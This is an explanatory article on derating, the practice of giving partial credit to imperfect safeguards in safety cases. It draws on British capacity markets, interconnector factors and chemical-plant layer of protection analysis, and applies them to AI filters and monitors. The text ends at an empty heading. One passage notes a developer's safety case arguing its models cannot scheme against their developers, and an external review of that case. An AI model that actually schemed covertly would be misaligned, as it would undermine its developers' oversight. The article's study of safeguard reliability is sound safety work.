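# Crediting partially reliable AI safeguards in safety cases through derating

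## What does it mean to credit a safeguard, and what is derating?

Derating gives partial credit to a safeguard that works only part of the time. A safeguard here is anything meant to prevent a harmful event or limit its damage, whether a device, a program, a procedure or a person. If a power station has been ready to run on 90% of the occasions when the grid was short of power, planners who derate it count it as nine tenths of a station. The method is established in electricity supply, and engineers in chemical plants and other hazardous industries make closely related calculations for alarms, valves and shutdown systems. By analogy, the same arithmetic fits safeguards that involve AI, such as a program that monitors a plant for signs of trouble, or a filter that keeps a chatbot from giving out instructions for a weapon.

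Suppose a chatbot receives a hundred dangerous requests a year, and a filter stops nine out of ten. Anyone arguing that the chatbot is safe enough must decide how much credit to give the filter. Full credit means assuming that the filter always works, although ten requests get through. No credit means leaving the filter out of the argument and planning for all hundred requests. This is cautious, but it overstates the number that get through by a factor of ten and makes the chatbot look no safer than one without a filter. Partial credit means counting ninety requests as stopped and treating the other ten as a risk that something else must deal with.

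Developers cannot guarantee that a guard will deserve full credit under every policy, because some policies have no perfect guard. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for a language model that can produce any finite string. A guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether each output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Developers can still enforce some policies exactly. The theorem has no bearing on how often a real guard errs, which anyone claiming partial credit must establish.

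### Safety cases

Engineers claim such credit in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them, because they expected detailed rules to lag behind a fast-changing industry. Safety cases spread to offshore oil and the railways after the disasters of the late 1980s, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

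Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors, in its June 2026 guide *Safety cases*, to look for a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion, for example that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is facts such as test results, calculations and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. For the filter, the claim might be that it cuts dangerous answers to a tenth, and the evidence might be last year's log. The argument would then be the reasons for treating last year's log as a guide to next year's requests, and most of the difficulty in derating is in justifying that step.

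*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists an objective and a scope, alongside argument and evidence, as components of a safety case. The objective sets how safe the system must be, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is presumed unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. In the paper's illustrative objective, a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. When a safety case uses a numerical threshold like this, the amount of credit given to each safeguard can decide whether the system passes.

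Developers of general-purpose models have begun to write safety cases, and outsiders have begun to review them. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models are unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against their developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that external reviewers obtain the documents that identify hazards, quantify risks and derive safety requirements, which is where a credit figure for a safeguard would belong. The reviewers in this case had no such documents, because DeepMind had published none with its paper.

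Habli and colleagues concede that the practice can degenerate into paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan showed, and that there is no robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation. Numerical credit could arguably make the paperwork problem worse, because a figure such as 0.9 looks like a measurement even if nobody measured it.

### From demands to risk

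The calculation starts with the demand, an occasion on which the safeguard is needed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". For the filter, only a dangerous request is a demand, so correctly handling a million harmless requests gives no evidence of how it will handle a dangerous one.

Whether the safeguard stops a given demand depends on its availability, its coverage and its effectiveness. Availability is the fraction of time, or of demands, for which it is in working order. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, defines it as the probability that a system is functional at a given point in time, and cites a standard under which time out for testing or maintenance counts against it. Coverage is the fraction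 of demands that fall where the safeguard can see or reach them; a filter on a company's own website covers none of the requests that arrive through a customer's software. Effectiveness is the fraction of demands stopped, among those that meet a working safeguard within its coverage. Multiplied together, they give the fraction of all demands that the safeguard stops, written D:

D = availability × coverage × effectiveness

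The product is correct only if availability is the same for demands within coverage as for all demands. Availability is also hard to measure because operators usually log hours, not demands. Hours are a fair substitute if a demand is equally likely to occur at any time, a condition that appears in AIChE's glossary entry for *known demands*. A filter that tends to crash under heavy traffic does not meet this condition.

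The credit itself is a reduction in risk, and for a safeguard that prevents the harmful event outright it follows from one line:

remaining frequency = demand frequency × (1 − D)

The term 1 − D is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the safeguard fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. A filter with D = 0.9 has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 and a risk reduction factor of 10.

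*Risk Reduction Factor*, by the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives an example from a plant. A valve downstream of a pump fails shut once in ten years. Each time, the pump's seal fails, and the escaping material has a 30% chance of catching fire, so the plant averages 0.03 fires a year. The plant then adds a device that detects the loss of flow and stops the pump before the seal fails, but the device fails to do so one time in ten. The seal now fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, and 30% of those failures cause a fire, which gives 0.003 fires a year, a tenth of the original rate.

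The tenfold reduction depends on the device being purely preventive. Kenexis replaces the pump trip with a fire detector and water deluge that also fail one time in ten. A fire costs $1 million if the deluge fails and $50,000 if it works. The expected annual loss falls from $30,000 to $4,350 ($3,000 from fires where the deluge fails and $1,350 from fires where it works), a factor of 6.9. Similarly, a monitor that closes a user's account after one harmful answer has gone out allows some damage even when it works. The calculation for such safeguards has to include the damage each event causes as well as the number of events.

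*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measures an AI guardrail's "residual risk", a close counterpart to failure on demand. Its formula gives the chance that the guardrail accepts content, given that the content is harmful, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand. But the paper's wording describes the chance that a model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it. This is nearer to the remaining frequency because it also depends on how often the model generates harmful content.

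Plant engineers often call this whole failure probability unavailability. The definition in ISO/TR 12489, a 2013 technical report on reliability, is reproduced in the lexicon of the drilling contractors' association IADC and covers both failures that occurred before the demand and failures that the demand caused. For safety functions that operate no more than once a year, *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) likewise equates the average probability of failure on demand with mean unavailability over the interval between full tests. For an AI filter, it is better to keep effectiveness separate from unavailability, because a filter can run exactly as built and still let a dangerous request through.

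### Applying the factor

A derating factor is a number between 0 and 1 that is multiplied by a safeguard's nominal protection to give its credit, D. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests in its developer's tests, so its nominal protection is 0.95. In service, the filter is in working order for 90% of requests, and 80% of requests pass through channels it covers. The derating factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and D is 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684. About 32 of every 100 dangerous requests therefore get through, rather than the 5 expected from the test result alone.

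The derating factor must multiply the fraction of demands stopped, not the risk reduction factor. A filter that stops 95% of demands has a risk reduction factor of 20. Derating it to 72% gives a stopped fraction of 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684, and so a risk reduction factor of 1 / (1 − 0.684), or about 3.2. Taking 72% of the original risk reduction factor would give 14.4, which is far too high.

Errors of this size can change a decision. Suppose a developer estimates that, without the filter, the chance of a catastrophe is five in ten million per year, while the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is one in ten million. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of demands the filter stops, the estimated risk based on the undiscounted test result is a quarter of the limit. Based on the derated figure, it is about one and a half times the limit, so the developer needs further protection or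 a narrower deployment.

The usual remedy is to add another safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that in defences for AI systems "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It starts by multiplying the layers' miss probabilities, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two filters that each miss one request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same requests.

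### The availability ceiling

D cannot exceed any of the fractions that make it up. A safeguard available for 90% of demands therefore stops at most 90% of them, and cuts the frequency of harm at most tenfold, however well it works when available. In general, the risk reduction factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − availability). The figures below assume full coverage.

| Effectiveness when working | Risk reduction factor at 90% availability | Risk reduction factor at 99% availability |
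|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

At 90% availability, improving the filter from 99% effective to perfect raises the risk reduction factor from 9.2 to 10, which would hardly justify the work. Cutting downtime to 1% without changing the filter raises the factor from 9.2 to 50. Coverage limits the factor in the same way. The filter with a derating factor of 0.72 could not exceed a risk reduction factor of about 3.6, even if it caught every dangerous request it examined.

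Availability over demands limits the credit a safeguard can receive. If a service refuses all requests while its filter is down, it processes no request without a working filter, so the outage denies users service but does not reduce the filter's credit.

### The word "derating"

The term "derating" comes from electricity supply, where some markets pay generators for being ready to produce power. *Capacity Value of Solar Power and Other Variable Generation* (2020) describes de-rating factors as the most common way to account for different technologies' contributions in these markets. A generator is paid for only part of its nameplate capacity, which is its output at full power. For conventional power stations, the discount is typically based on mean availability.

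"Derating" has no established usage for AI safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is the closest work in purpose. It sketches an argument that a model with its safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set threshold. Such an argument requires some estimate of how much the safeguards achieve, and derating is one way to constrain that estimate.

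In electronics, derating means running a part below its rated maximum so that it lasts longer or does not overheat. A transistor rated for 100 watts at 25°C, for example, might be limited to about 40 watts in a hot enclosure. Derating a safeguard changes only what the safety case claims for it, not how the safeguard operates.

A derating factor describes observed shortfalls, such as hours out of service or traffic that bypassed the filter, whereas a safety margin allows for what nobody has observed yet. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a margin for the capability that a model may gain from a year of better prompting and supporting software. A safety case may well need both, but they should appear as separate figures. ONR asks for "appropriate conservatism and allowance for uncertainty" but also warns against piling up undue over-conservatism. If the record supports a factor of 0.72 and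 the developer enters 0.6 to be safe, a reviewer who sees only the 0.6 may well take off a further margin for the same uncertainty.

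## How do electricity markets turn past availability into a discount?

Britain's capacity market pays power stations to be ready to generate, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) buys this capacity in auctions held one year and four years ahead. Owners who win must deliver the promised capacity during a shortage or risk a financial penalty, according to NESO's *Capacity Market*. In the four-year-ahead auction that closed in March 2026, NESO bought about 40,100 megawatts (MW) from 691 units.

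If NESO counted stations at their nameplate output, it would buy too little capacity. Suppose the country needs 40,000 MW on a winter evening and every station is ready 90% of the time. Stations with a combined nameplate output of 40,000 MW would supply only 36,000 MW on average. If NESO instead counted each station at 90% of its nameplate output, it would buy about 44,400 MW of capacity, which would supply the needed 40,000 MW on average.

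### From seven winters to one factor

Under the UK government's *Capacity Market Rules Consolidation 2026* (2026), NESO calculates a factor each year for every class of generating technology, so all combined-cycle gas turbines, for example, receive the same factor. For most conventional classes, the calculation uses the previous seven winters, from December through February. It includes only weekday half-hours between 7am and 7pm, and only the 50% of those with the highest national demand, which leaves roughly 800 half-hours a winter.

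In each of these half-hours, every large station declared the most it could export to the grid at that moment. NESO adds up a station's declared figures and, in effect, divides the total by what it would have been if the station had declared its maximum every time. That maximum is the highest figure the station declared each winter, after NESO discards the top 5% as outliers. A station that declared its maximum half the time and zero the rest of the time therefore scores 50%. If it had declared half its maximum for the rest, it would score 75%.

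The factor is the average of these scores across the class, weighted by size. In a class of two stations, one of 800 MW with a score of 95% and one of 200 MW with a score of 70%, the weighted average is (800 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 90%. Both owners receive 90%, although the smaller station scored only 70%. NESO still gets the right total, because 90% of 1,000 MW is what the two stations have supplied between them.

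The rules aim for a percentage that reflects availability during actual shortages. Shortages are too rare to supply the data, since the reliability standard allows for three hours of expected shortfall a year. The calculation instead uses availability in half-hours of high demand, which add up to about 400 hours each winter. The resulting percentage will be too high if stations tend to fail together in the weather that causes shortages.

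### The factors, and one plant in megawatts

In early 2014, before the first auction, the UK government circulated indicative derating factors calculated from seven years of data ending in winter 2012/13. It gave each average alongside a lower value, two standard deviations below.

| Technology | Average availability | Two standard deviations lower |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped storage | 96% | 90% |
| Open-cycle gas turbines | 92% | 82% |
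| Coal | 88% | 84% |
| Gas | 85% | 77% |
| Hydro | 84% | 72% |
| Oil | 82% | 68% |
| Nuclear | 81% | 71% |

The present rules use only the average. This is reasonable for a buyer with a large fleet, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across stations. If 100 equal stations are each ready 90% of the time and fail independently, between 84 and 96 of them will be ready about 95% of the time. The lower column would matter more to anyone who depends on a single station, because they have no other stations to offset its failures.

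Gas plants now receive a factor of about 91%. Montel's *GB capacity market prequalification review* lists KLCP, a new 540 MW combined-cycle plant, as counting for 490 MW in the delivery year 2029/30. Argus Media reported that an older plant, the 850 MW Sutton Bridge station, won an agreement for 773 MW in an earlier auction, which is the same proportion. The factor may have risen from 85% partly because the method changed, since an independent review of the calculation was still under way when the government circulated the 2014 table.

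The auction for 2029/30 cleared at £27.10 per kilowatt per year. At that price, a 540 MW plant counted as 490 MW earns about £13.3 million a year. It would earn £14.6 million if it were paid on its full capacity, so the discount costs the owner about £1.4 million. At the 2014 factor of 85%, the same plant would have counted as 459 MW.

Batteries are discounted much more heavily. Montel counts 22 GW of them competing in the same auction, derated to 6.9 GW, or about 31% of their full capacity. A battery can work perfectly and still run flat before a shortage ends, so its past availability would greatly overstate its worth. For short-duration batteries, as for wind and solar power, the rules replace average availability with an estimate of how much perfectly reliable capacity would do the same job.

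### Interconnectors: too few to average

An interconnector is a high-voltage cable that links Britain's grid to another country's. It can fail to deliver power because the cable has broken down or because the other country has none to spare. The government handles these two risks separately. An independent panel first recommends a factor for each country that reflects the chance of imports arriving. For 2030/31, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) recommended 62% for Ireland, 75% for Norway, and 71% for France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany. The panel stressed that it was not highly confident that these values were accurate to within one percentage point. The government then applies a technical adjustment for the cable's own reliability.

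The technical adjustment resembles the derating of a gas plant, but there is less data to base it on. The consultancy LCP Delta examined this problem in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Electricity interconnectors’ contribution to security of supply* (2025). The factor for a technology class may draw on data from tens or hundreds of stations, but each interconnector needs its own factor because the cables differ in length, age and equipment. One accident can therefore dominate a cable's record. Using the record of older cables for a new one would penalise it for faults that its better equipment might avoid.

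North Sea Link, the cable to Norway, opened in October 2021. An engineering model, which combines the failure rates and repair times of a cable's components, had estimated its availability at 90.5% or more. In its first winter, its availability during high-demand half-hours was 55.3% of full capacity, partly because the Norwegian grid operator restricted flows while engineers commissioned the cable. Availability was 71.0% when measured against the flow the operator allowed. The next winter it was 99.6%.

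LCP Delta therefore calculated the factors twice, once counting every outage and once excluding events it judged outside the cable's technical capability or unlikely to recur. The two results for 2022 differed widely for four of the cables.

| Interconnector | Main event | Factor with all outages counted | Factor with selected events set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BritNed (Netherlands) | Cable fault, winter 2020/21 | 88.5% | 99.7% |
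| IFA1 (France) | Fire at the terminal, September 2021 | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| North Sea Link (Norway) | Flow restricted during commissioning | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Moyle (Northern Ireland) | Reductions ordered by the grid operator | 77.1% | 100% |

LCP Delta recommended excluding such events after expert scrutiny, because the resulting factors were steadier and did not penalise owners for things they could not control. This argument has some force for BritNed, whose owner had repaired the fault and whose availability had otherwise never fallen below 98.5%. It is harder to apply to Moyle, because the grid operator reduced the cable's capacity for the whole of winter 2019/20 and periodically in every winter afterwards, so the reductions look like an ongoing limit on the cable. A factor of 100% may be fair to Moyle's owner, but it credits the cable with capacity that was repeatedly unavailable.

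A safety case has to count downtime from the grid's perspective, because a monitor protects nobody while it is off, even if an operator switched it off for reasons its developer could not control. LCP Delta partly accepted this point. It wanted NESO to consider the excluded events elsewhere in its planning, without counting them twice.

Neither set of factors predicted later availability well. Auctions take place four years ahead, so the factor applied to IFA1 for 2021/22 would have been based on records up to winter 2016/17, long before the fire. For most of the cables that had no such shock, the factors were reasonably close to later availability, although the comparison covered only two years.

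### The 2026 revision

In May 2026 the government adopted a version of the method, which it set out in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Updated technical adjustment methodology for de-rating interconnectors in the Capacity Market* (2026). A cable with less than one winter on record receives the lowest value in the range that the engineering model gives. A cable with seven or more winters receives its average availability in high-demand half-hours over the last seven, as a gas plant would, except that the cable is judged on its own record alone. In between, the department blends the two:

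factor = (M₁ × model estimate + total actual availability) / (M₁ + total maximum availability)

Maximum availability is the cable's installed capacity added up over the high-demand half-hours, and M₁ is that sum for its first winter. The formula counts the model's estimate as one extra winter of data, so the estimate carries half the weight after one real winter and about a seventh after six. LCP Delta considered using Bayesian statistics to decide when a cable's own record could be used without the model's estimate, but saw the added complexity as a drawback.

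The department's worked example uses invented data for a 0.8 GW cable with a model estimate of 98%. The first winter has 780 high-demand half-hours, so maximum availability is 780 × 0.8 = 624. Actual availability totals 506.4, or 81.2% of the maximum. The factor becomes (624 × 0.98 + 506.4) / (624 + 624) = 89.6%. Later winters change the factor less.

| Winters on record | Availability in the latest winter | Factor |
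|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 98.0% |
| 1 | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| 7 | 98.6% | 93.4% |

After seven winters, the calculation no longer uses the model's estimate, but it still includes the poor first winter. The other six winters average 95.3%, so the first lowers the cable's average by about two percentage points until an eighth winter replaces it in the window.

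The published formula does not exclude any events. It measures availability against full installed capacity and counts both planned and unplanned outages, which is stricter than LCP Delta had recommended. An owner's one way to clear a bad record is to refurbish the cable, which the department may then treat as new. In July, the energy minister confirmed in *Security of Electricity Supply* (Shanks, 2026) that the interconnector factors for 2030/31 take the updated technical figures into account.

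### When outages are partial

A demand-side unit is a group of customers who agree to use less electricity, or to start their own generators, when the grid is short of power. Such a group rarely fails as a whole. If one factory out of twenty cannot switch off its machines, the other nineteen still can.

In 2016, the regulator of the island of Ireland's electricity market consulted on a derating method that it had asked the grid operators to develop. EirGrid and SONI's *Capacity Requirement and De-rating Methodology* (2016) describes the method. The supplier Electric Ireland (2016) objected that a two-state model, in which a unit is either on or off, misdescribes demand-side units. Suppose a unit is supposed to provide 10 MW and falls 1 MW short in half of all half-hours. On average, 5% of its capacity is unavailable, but a record that counts every shortfall as a full outage would put the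 figure at 50%.

Electric Ireland calculated a forced outage rate of 6.1% for its own unit from January 2015 to September 2016. The grid operators' figure for the whole group, which also included small generators, was 24.7%. The company showed that a two-state record would exaggerate outages, but it could not show that this explained the whole gap because it could not tell how the operators had classified past outages.

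Some of the gap came from Electric Ireland's own definitions. It counted a reduction as forced only if it was announced on the day, and as scheduled if it was announced the day before. Its scheduled outage rate was therefore high, at 13.4% against 4.5% for the group. Counting both kinds of outage, the company's unit was unavailable 19.5% of the time and the group 29.2%, a much smaller proportional gap than for forced outages alone. The unit was also instructed to act only three times in those 21 months, so its outage rate rests almost entirely on what the company declared the unit could do.

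The British rules avoid the two-state problem by adding up megawatts, so a partial outage counts in proportion. For demand-side units, NESO has divided declared availability by contracted volume, using three winters of data from a reserve service in which some of these providers took part. The expert panel called this an "expedient solution" rather than an accurate measure of how demand-side units perform. The reserve service has since ended, and the government is working on a replacement method. The panel expects different kinds of customer to need different factors.

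### What the record has to contain

A developer could average a single chatbot filter's past performance as easily as a gas fleet's, but would probably lack the population of similar units that makes the average trustworthy. The British grid is starting to have this problem with nuclear power. Only five stations still operate, most of them near the end of their lives, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's panel is concerned about the data behind their derating factor. The panel also warns that past records may predict the availability of gas plants less well as the plants age, and that the factors make no added allowance for long winter outages, which may become more common.

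"Available" must also mean the same thing for every unit. A station's owner declares its limit, and an owner whose payments depend on the class average has some reason to be optimistic. As a check, the UK government's rules normally require an existing station that applies for an auction to identify three half-hours, on separate days in the previous two years, in which it delivered at least its derated capacity. This is a light test of reliability, but it rules out a station that cannot reach the claimed output at all. A filter's uptime log would need a similar check, such as test requests sent through the live system, to show that the filter was able to block when it was logged as running.

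Outsiders can repeat much of the calculation for interconnectors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero takes all its data for the technical adjustment from public databases, and European law requires grid operators to publish availability data. The department checks competing sources against independent benchmarks before choosing one for each cable. NESO publishes the demand figures that determine which half-hours count, and its *Capacity Market De-Rating Factors* lists the resulting factors by auction and technology. An owner who thinks a factor is wrong can therefore dispute particular outages and half-hours. Electric Ireland could not do this in 2016 because nobody had published how the operators classified the outages.

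## How do hazardous plants credit protection that works only under some conditions?

Engineers in a chemical plant would usually give no credit to a safeguard that works 70% of the times it is needed, whereas an electricity planner counts a power station that is ready 70% of the time as 70% of a station. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method these engineers use widely, commonly accepts only safeguards that cut the frequency of an accident at least tenfold, and a 70% reliable safeguard cuts it by a factor of 3.3. Fire and gas detectors fit this rule so badly that engineers developed a separate calculation for them, which is process safety's closest equivalent to derating.

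### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies developed LOPA in the 1990s, and AIChE published the first textbook on it in 2001. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reviews its use since then. Bridges and Dowell were the textbook's principal authors. All three work for the LOPA originators' consultancy, which carries out LOPA studies for clients, so they have an interest in how companies apply the method.

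LOPA takes one scenario at a time, meaning one cause and one consequence. Suppose the cause is a failed level controller and the consequence is an overflowing petrol tank. The analyst first estimates the frequency of the initiating event, here the controller's failure, at once in ten years. The next step is to list the safeguards that could still prevent the overflow and strike out any that fail certain tests. Suppose two remain: an alarm with an operator who responds to it, which together fail one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off that fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying gives the frequency of the accident:

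0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

Finally, the analyst compares this frequency with the highest the company will tolerate. If the limit is 0.00001 a year, the frequency must fall by another factor of ten, so the company must add a safeguard that fails at most one time in ten.

As with the two chatbot filters earlier, the safeguards must fail independently of one another. They must also be independent of the initiating event, as Jahanian (2025) points out in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*. If the alarm reads the same gauge as the controller and that gauge fails, the alarm will stay silent. The true frequency is then 0.001 a year, ten times the estimate.

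LOPA uses deliberately coarse figures. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a failure probability is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so they round to powers of ten and add the exponents. A safeguard that cuts risk by less than a factor of ten does not amount to one full step on this scale.

### The tests for an independent protection layer

A safeguard that passes the tests is an independent protection layer. According to the consultancy Primatech, companies must decide which criteria to apply. The usual lists of criteria overlap heavily, though. Course slides from Purdue University give four tests, shown here with examples of safeguards that would fail them.

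| Test | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Someone designed it to prevent this hazard | General staff training |
| Independence | Neither the initiating event nor another layer can disable it | An alarm that relies on the gauge whose failure caused the overflow |
| Dependability | It cuts risk at least tenfold | A patrol that catches four overflows in five |
| Auditability | The company can track its performance | An operator's response that nobody has ever tested |

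In *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (2026), Bridges, Dowell and Massello list seven attributes, including security against unauthorised changes and a formal review before authorised ones.

A safeguard that fails any of the tests is assigned a failure probability of 1, which is the same as leaving it out. The patrol in the table fails one time in five, so counting it would cut the overflow frequency from 0.0001 to 0.00002 a year, which is twice the limit. LOPA doesn't count it, so the calculated frequency stays at ten times the limit and the company has to find a tenfold reduction elsewhere. The derated chatbot filter described earlier, which stops 68% of dangerous requests, would also get no credit.

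A plant's ordinary control loop earns either a factor of ten or no credit at all. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, caps the credit at a factor of ten, and a Kenexis podcast discusses a further limit of two credits per scenario.

LOPA sometimes reduces credit in steps. A relief valve opens when a vessel's pressure gets too high, but it cannot help if someone has left a nearby isolation valve closed. According to Bridges and colleagues, several companies found that their relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, while the isolation valves were in the wrong position 1% to 4% of the time despite tags marking them as sealed open. A relief valve that fails 1% of the time and sits behind a closed isolation valve 4% of the time has a combined failure probability of about 5%, or a risk reduction factor of 20. The committee that wrote AIChE's 2015 guidelines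 allowed such an arrangement a factor of 10 until the site either proves by independent audit that its error rate is below 0.5% or installs something more reliable than tags.

### Fire and gas detection

A fire and gas system detects a leak or a fire and then responds, for instance by sounding an alarm, stopping the process or spraying water. It can fail because no detector sees the fire, because the equipment is out of order, or because the response does not control the fire. The calculation has a factor for each:

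protection = detector coverage × safety availability × mitigation effectiveness

These are the derating formula's coverage, availability and effectiveness under slightly different names. Kenexis' *Fire and Gas Systems Engineering Handbook* (2013) multiplies coverage by availability, and the fuller model also includes mitigation effectiveness.

In a proposed addition to the industry's guidance, Kenexis describes a gas compressor building where flame detectors trigger a system that smothers fires with a dry chemical. The detectors cover 80% of fires, and the equipment is in working order 90% of the time. Kenexis doesn't set a value for the third factor, how often the chemical puts out a fire once released, but suppose it is 90%. Then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.648, so the system stops about 65% of fires, and the risk reduction factor is 1 / (1 − 0.648), or about 2.8.

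Better hardware would barely change the result.

| Coverage | Availability | Effectiveness | Fires stopped | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 71% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 90% | 72% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 97% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 11.5 |

Cutting downtime from 1% to 0.1% raises the factor from 3.5 to 3.6. Kenexis therefore considers it wasteful to require extremely reliable electronics in a system whose detectors will miss a tenth of fires anyway.

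Real coverage can fall well short of the 90% that a tenfold risk reduction requires. The International Society of Automation's technical report on fire and gas systems (ISA, 2018) cites an analysis by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of eight years of hydrocarbon releases, in which the effective detection rate was about 60% and many detections came late. At 60%, even a system with perfect equipment and a perfect response would have a risk reduction factor of only 2.5. Yet according to Kenexis, plant risk assessments often assume a figure such as "95% effective", which implies a factor of 20, and usually don't record why.

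Engineers measure detector coverage in two ways. Geographic coverage is the share of the floor area that the detectors cover. In one of the handbook's maps, at least two detectors cover 35% of the area, only one covers 25%, and none covers 40%. Coverage is therefore 60% for an alarm that any detector can trigger, but only 35% for a water spray that requires two. Scenario coverage is the share of possible leaks that the detectors cover, with each leak weighted by how often it is likely to occur. If 90% of leaks start at pumps that the detectors cover, scenario coverage is at least 90%, even if the detectors cover little of the floor. Credit should be based on scenario coverage, because it is a share of demands. Similarly, a filter on 80% of a chatbot's channels covers 80% of dangerous requests only if those requests are spread evenly across the channels.

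Mitigation effectiveness is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, and Kenexis warns against treating it as a single number. In the compressor building, the chemical may fail to put out the fire because the fire is too large, the ventilation removes the chemical or someone left a door open. A worker might then put the fire out by hand, or be injured in the attempt. Even if the chemical works, someone may walk in before the fumes have cleared. Kenexis recommends an event tree, a diagram that branches at each of these points and gives each outcome a probability and severity. The assumed 90% is a single number used in place of such a tree.

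Partial success causes a related problem, because a failure probability only distinguishes success from failure. Jahanian solves this by setting a threshold for success. For example, a smoke vent with many slats might count as open if at least 60% of them open. His method also allows for parts that several safeguards share. He applies it to a road tunnel with ten subsystems, including detectors, fans and drivers. Together they carry out five functions, such as extinguishing the fire and evacuating people. Each subsystem either works or does not, which gives 1,024 combinations, and the method assigns a probability and a consequence to each. If automatic smoke extraction fails one time in ten, the tunnel would have 0.024 catastrophic fires a year, above the limit of 0.001. To meet the limit, the failure probability of smoke extraction has to fall to 0.004.

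### Enabling conditions and conditional modifiers

Plants are also safer because of circumstances that aren't safeguards. An enabling condition is one that must hold for a scenario to begin, such as freezing weather if the scenario is a burst water pipe. A conditional modifier is the chance of a further step towards harm after something has gone wrong, such as escaped gas igniting, someone being nearby or that person dying. The 30% chance of fire in the earlier pump example is a conditional modifier. These factors lower the estimated risk as a safeguard does, but companies rarely test them or track changes to them.

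Leaving out conditional modifiers can badly overstate the risk. AIChE gives the example of a small building with nitrogen lines, where a large leak could suffocate anyone inside. Many leaks would be too small to make the air dangerous, but without a conditional modifier the analyst would treat every leak as a threat to life.

Including them is risky too, because it is easy to overlook how they relate to the rest of the scenario. Bridges and colleagues describe an electrically heated water pipe in Houston that loses power once a year. Houston has about one week of freezing weather a year, so multiplying by 1/52 gives an estimate of about 0.02 pipe freezes a year. But if the freezing weather causes the power failure, the pipe freezes once a year, and the estimate is about fifty times too low.

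In another example, a chemical reaction takes eight hours and can run out of control only during a critical two-hour period. An analyst can leave out cooling failures that occur outside those two hours only if someone confirms, just before the period begins, that the cooling works. Otherwise, the cooling may already have failed unnoticed, and the reaction will run away as soon as the critical period begins.

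Analysts also sometimes count the same condition twice. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found several cases among 15 studies of British fuel depots, which operators had submitted to HSE after an overfilled petrol tank exploded at Buncefield in 2005. Some studies used low staffing to justify a low chance that anyone would be in the danger zone, and again to justify a low chance of death. If low staffing cuts the estimated risk tenfold, counting it twice cuts it a hundredfold. Low staffing also means fewer people are around to notice an overflow, which should raise the estimated risk.

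The same error can arise from a company's tolerance limits. Some companies' limits for the size of a release already allow for the chance that it ignites and kills someone. An analyst who then multiplies by the chance of ignition counts it twice. A chatbot developer would make this mistake if it lowered the expected number of dangerous requests to account for its bans on offenders, then also credited the bans as a safeguard.

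Conditional modifiers can greatly reduce a risk estimate. One study reviewed by Chambers and colleagues multiplied a 9% chance of ignition, a 50% chance of death, a 46% chance of calm weather and a 1.9% chance that nobody would detect the overflow, which cut the estimated risk about 2,500-fold before the analyst counted any protection layers. Bridges and colleagues checked about 200 scenarios for one large client and judged that it had misused the modifiers for vessel rupture and the presence of people about 90% of the time. That figure is hardly neutral, because they were applying their own rules and Bridges and Dowell had opposed these modifiers for years, but the client is revising its rules in response to the findings.

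### The dispute over partial credit

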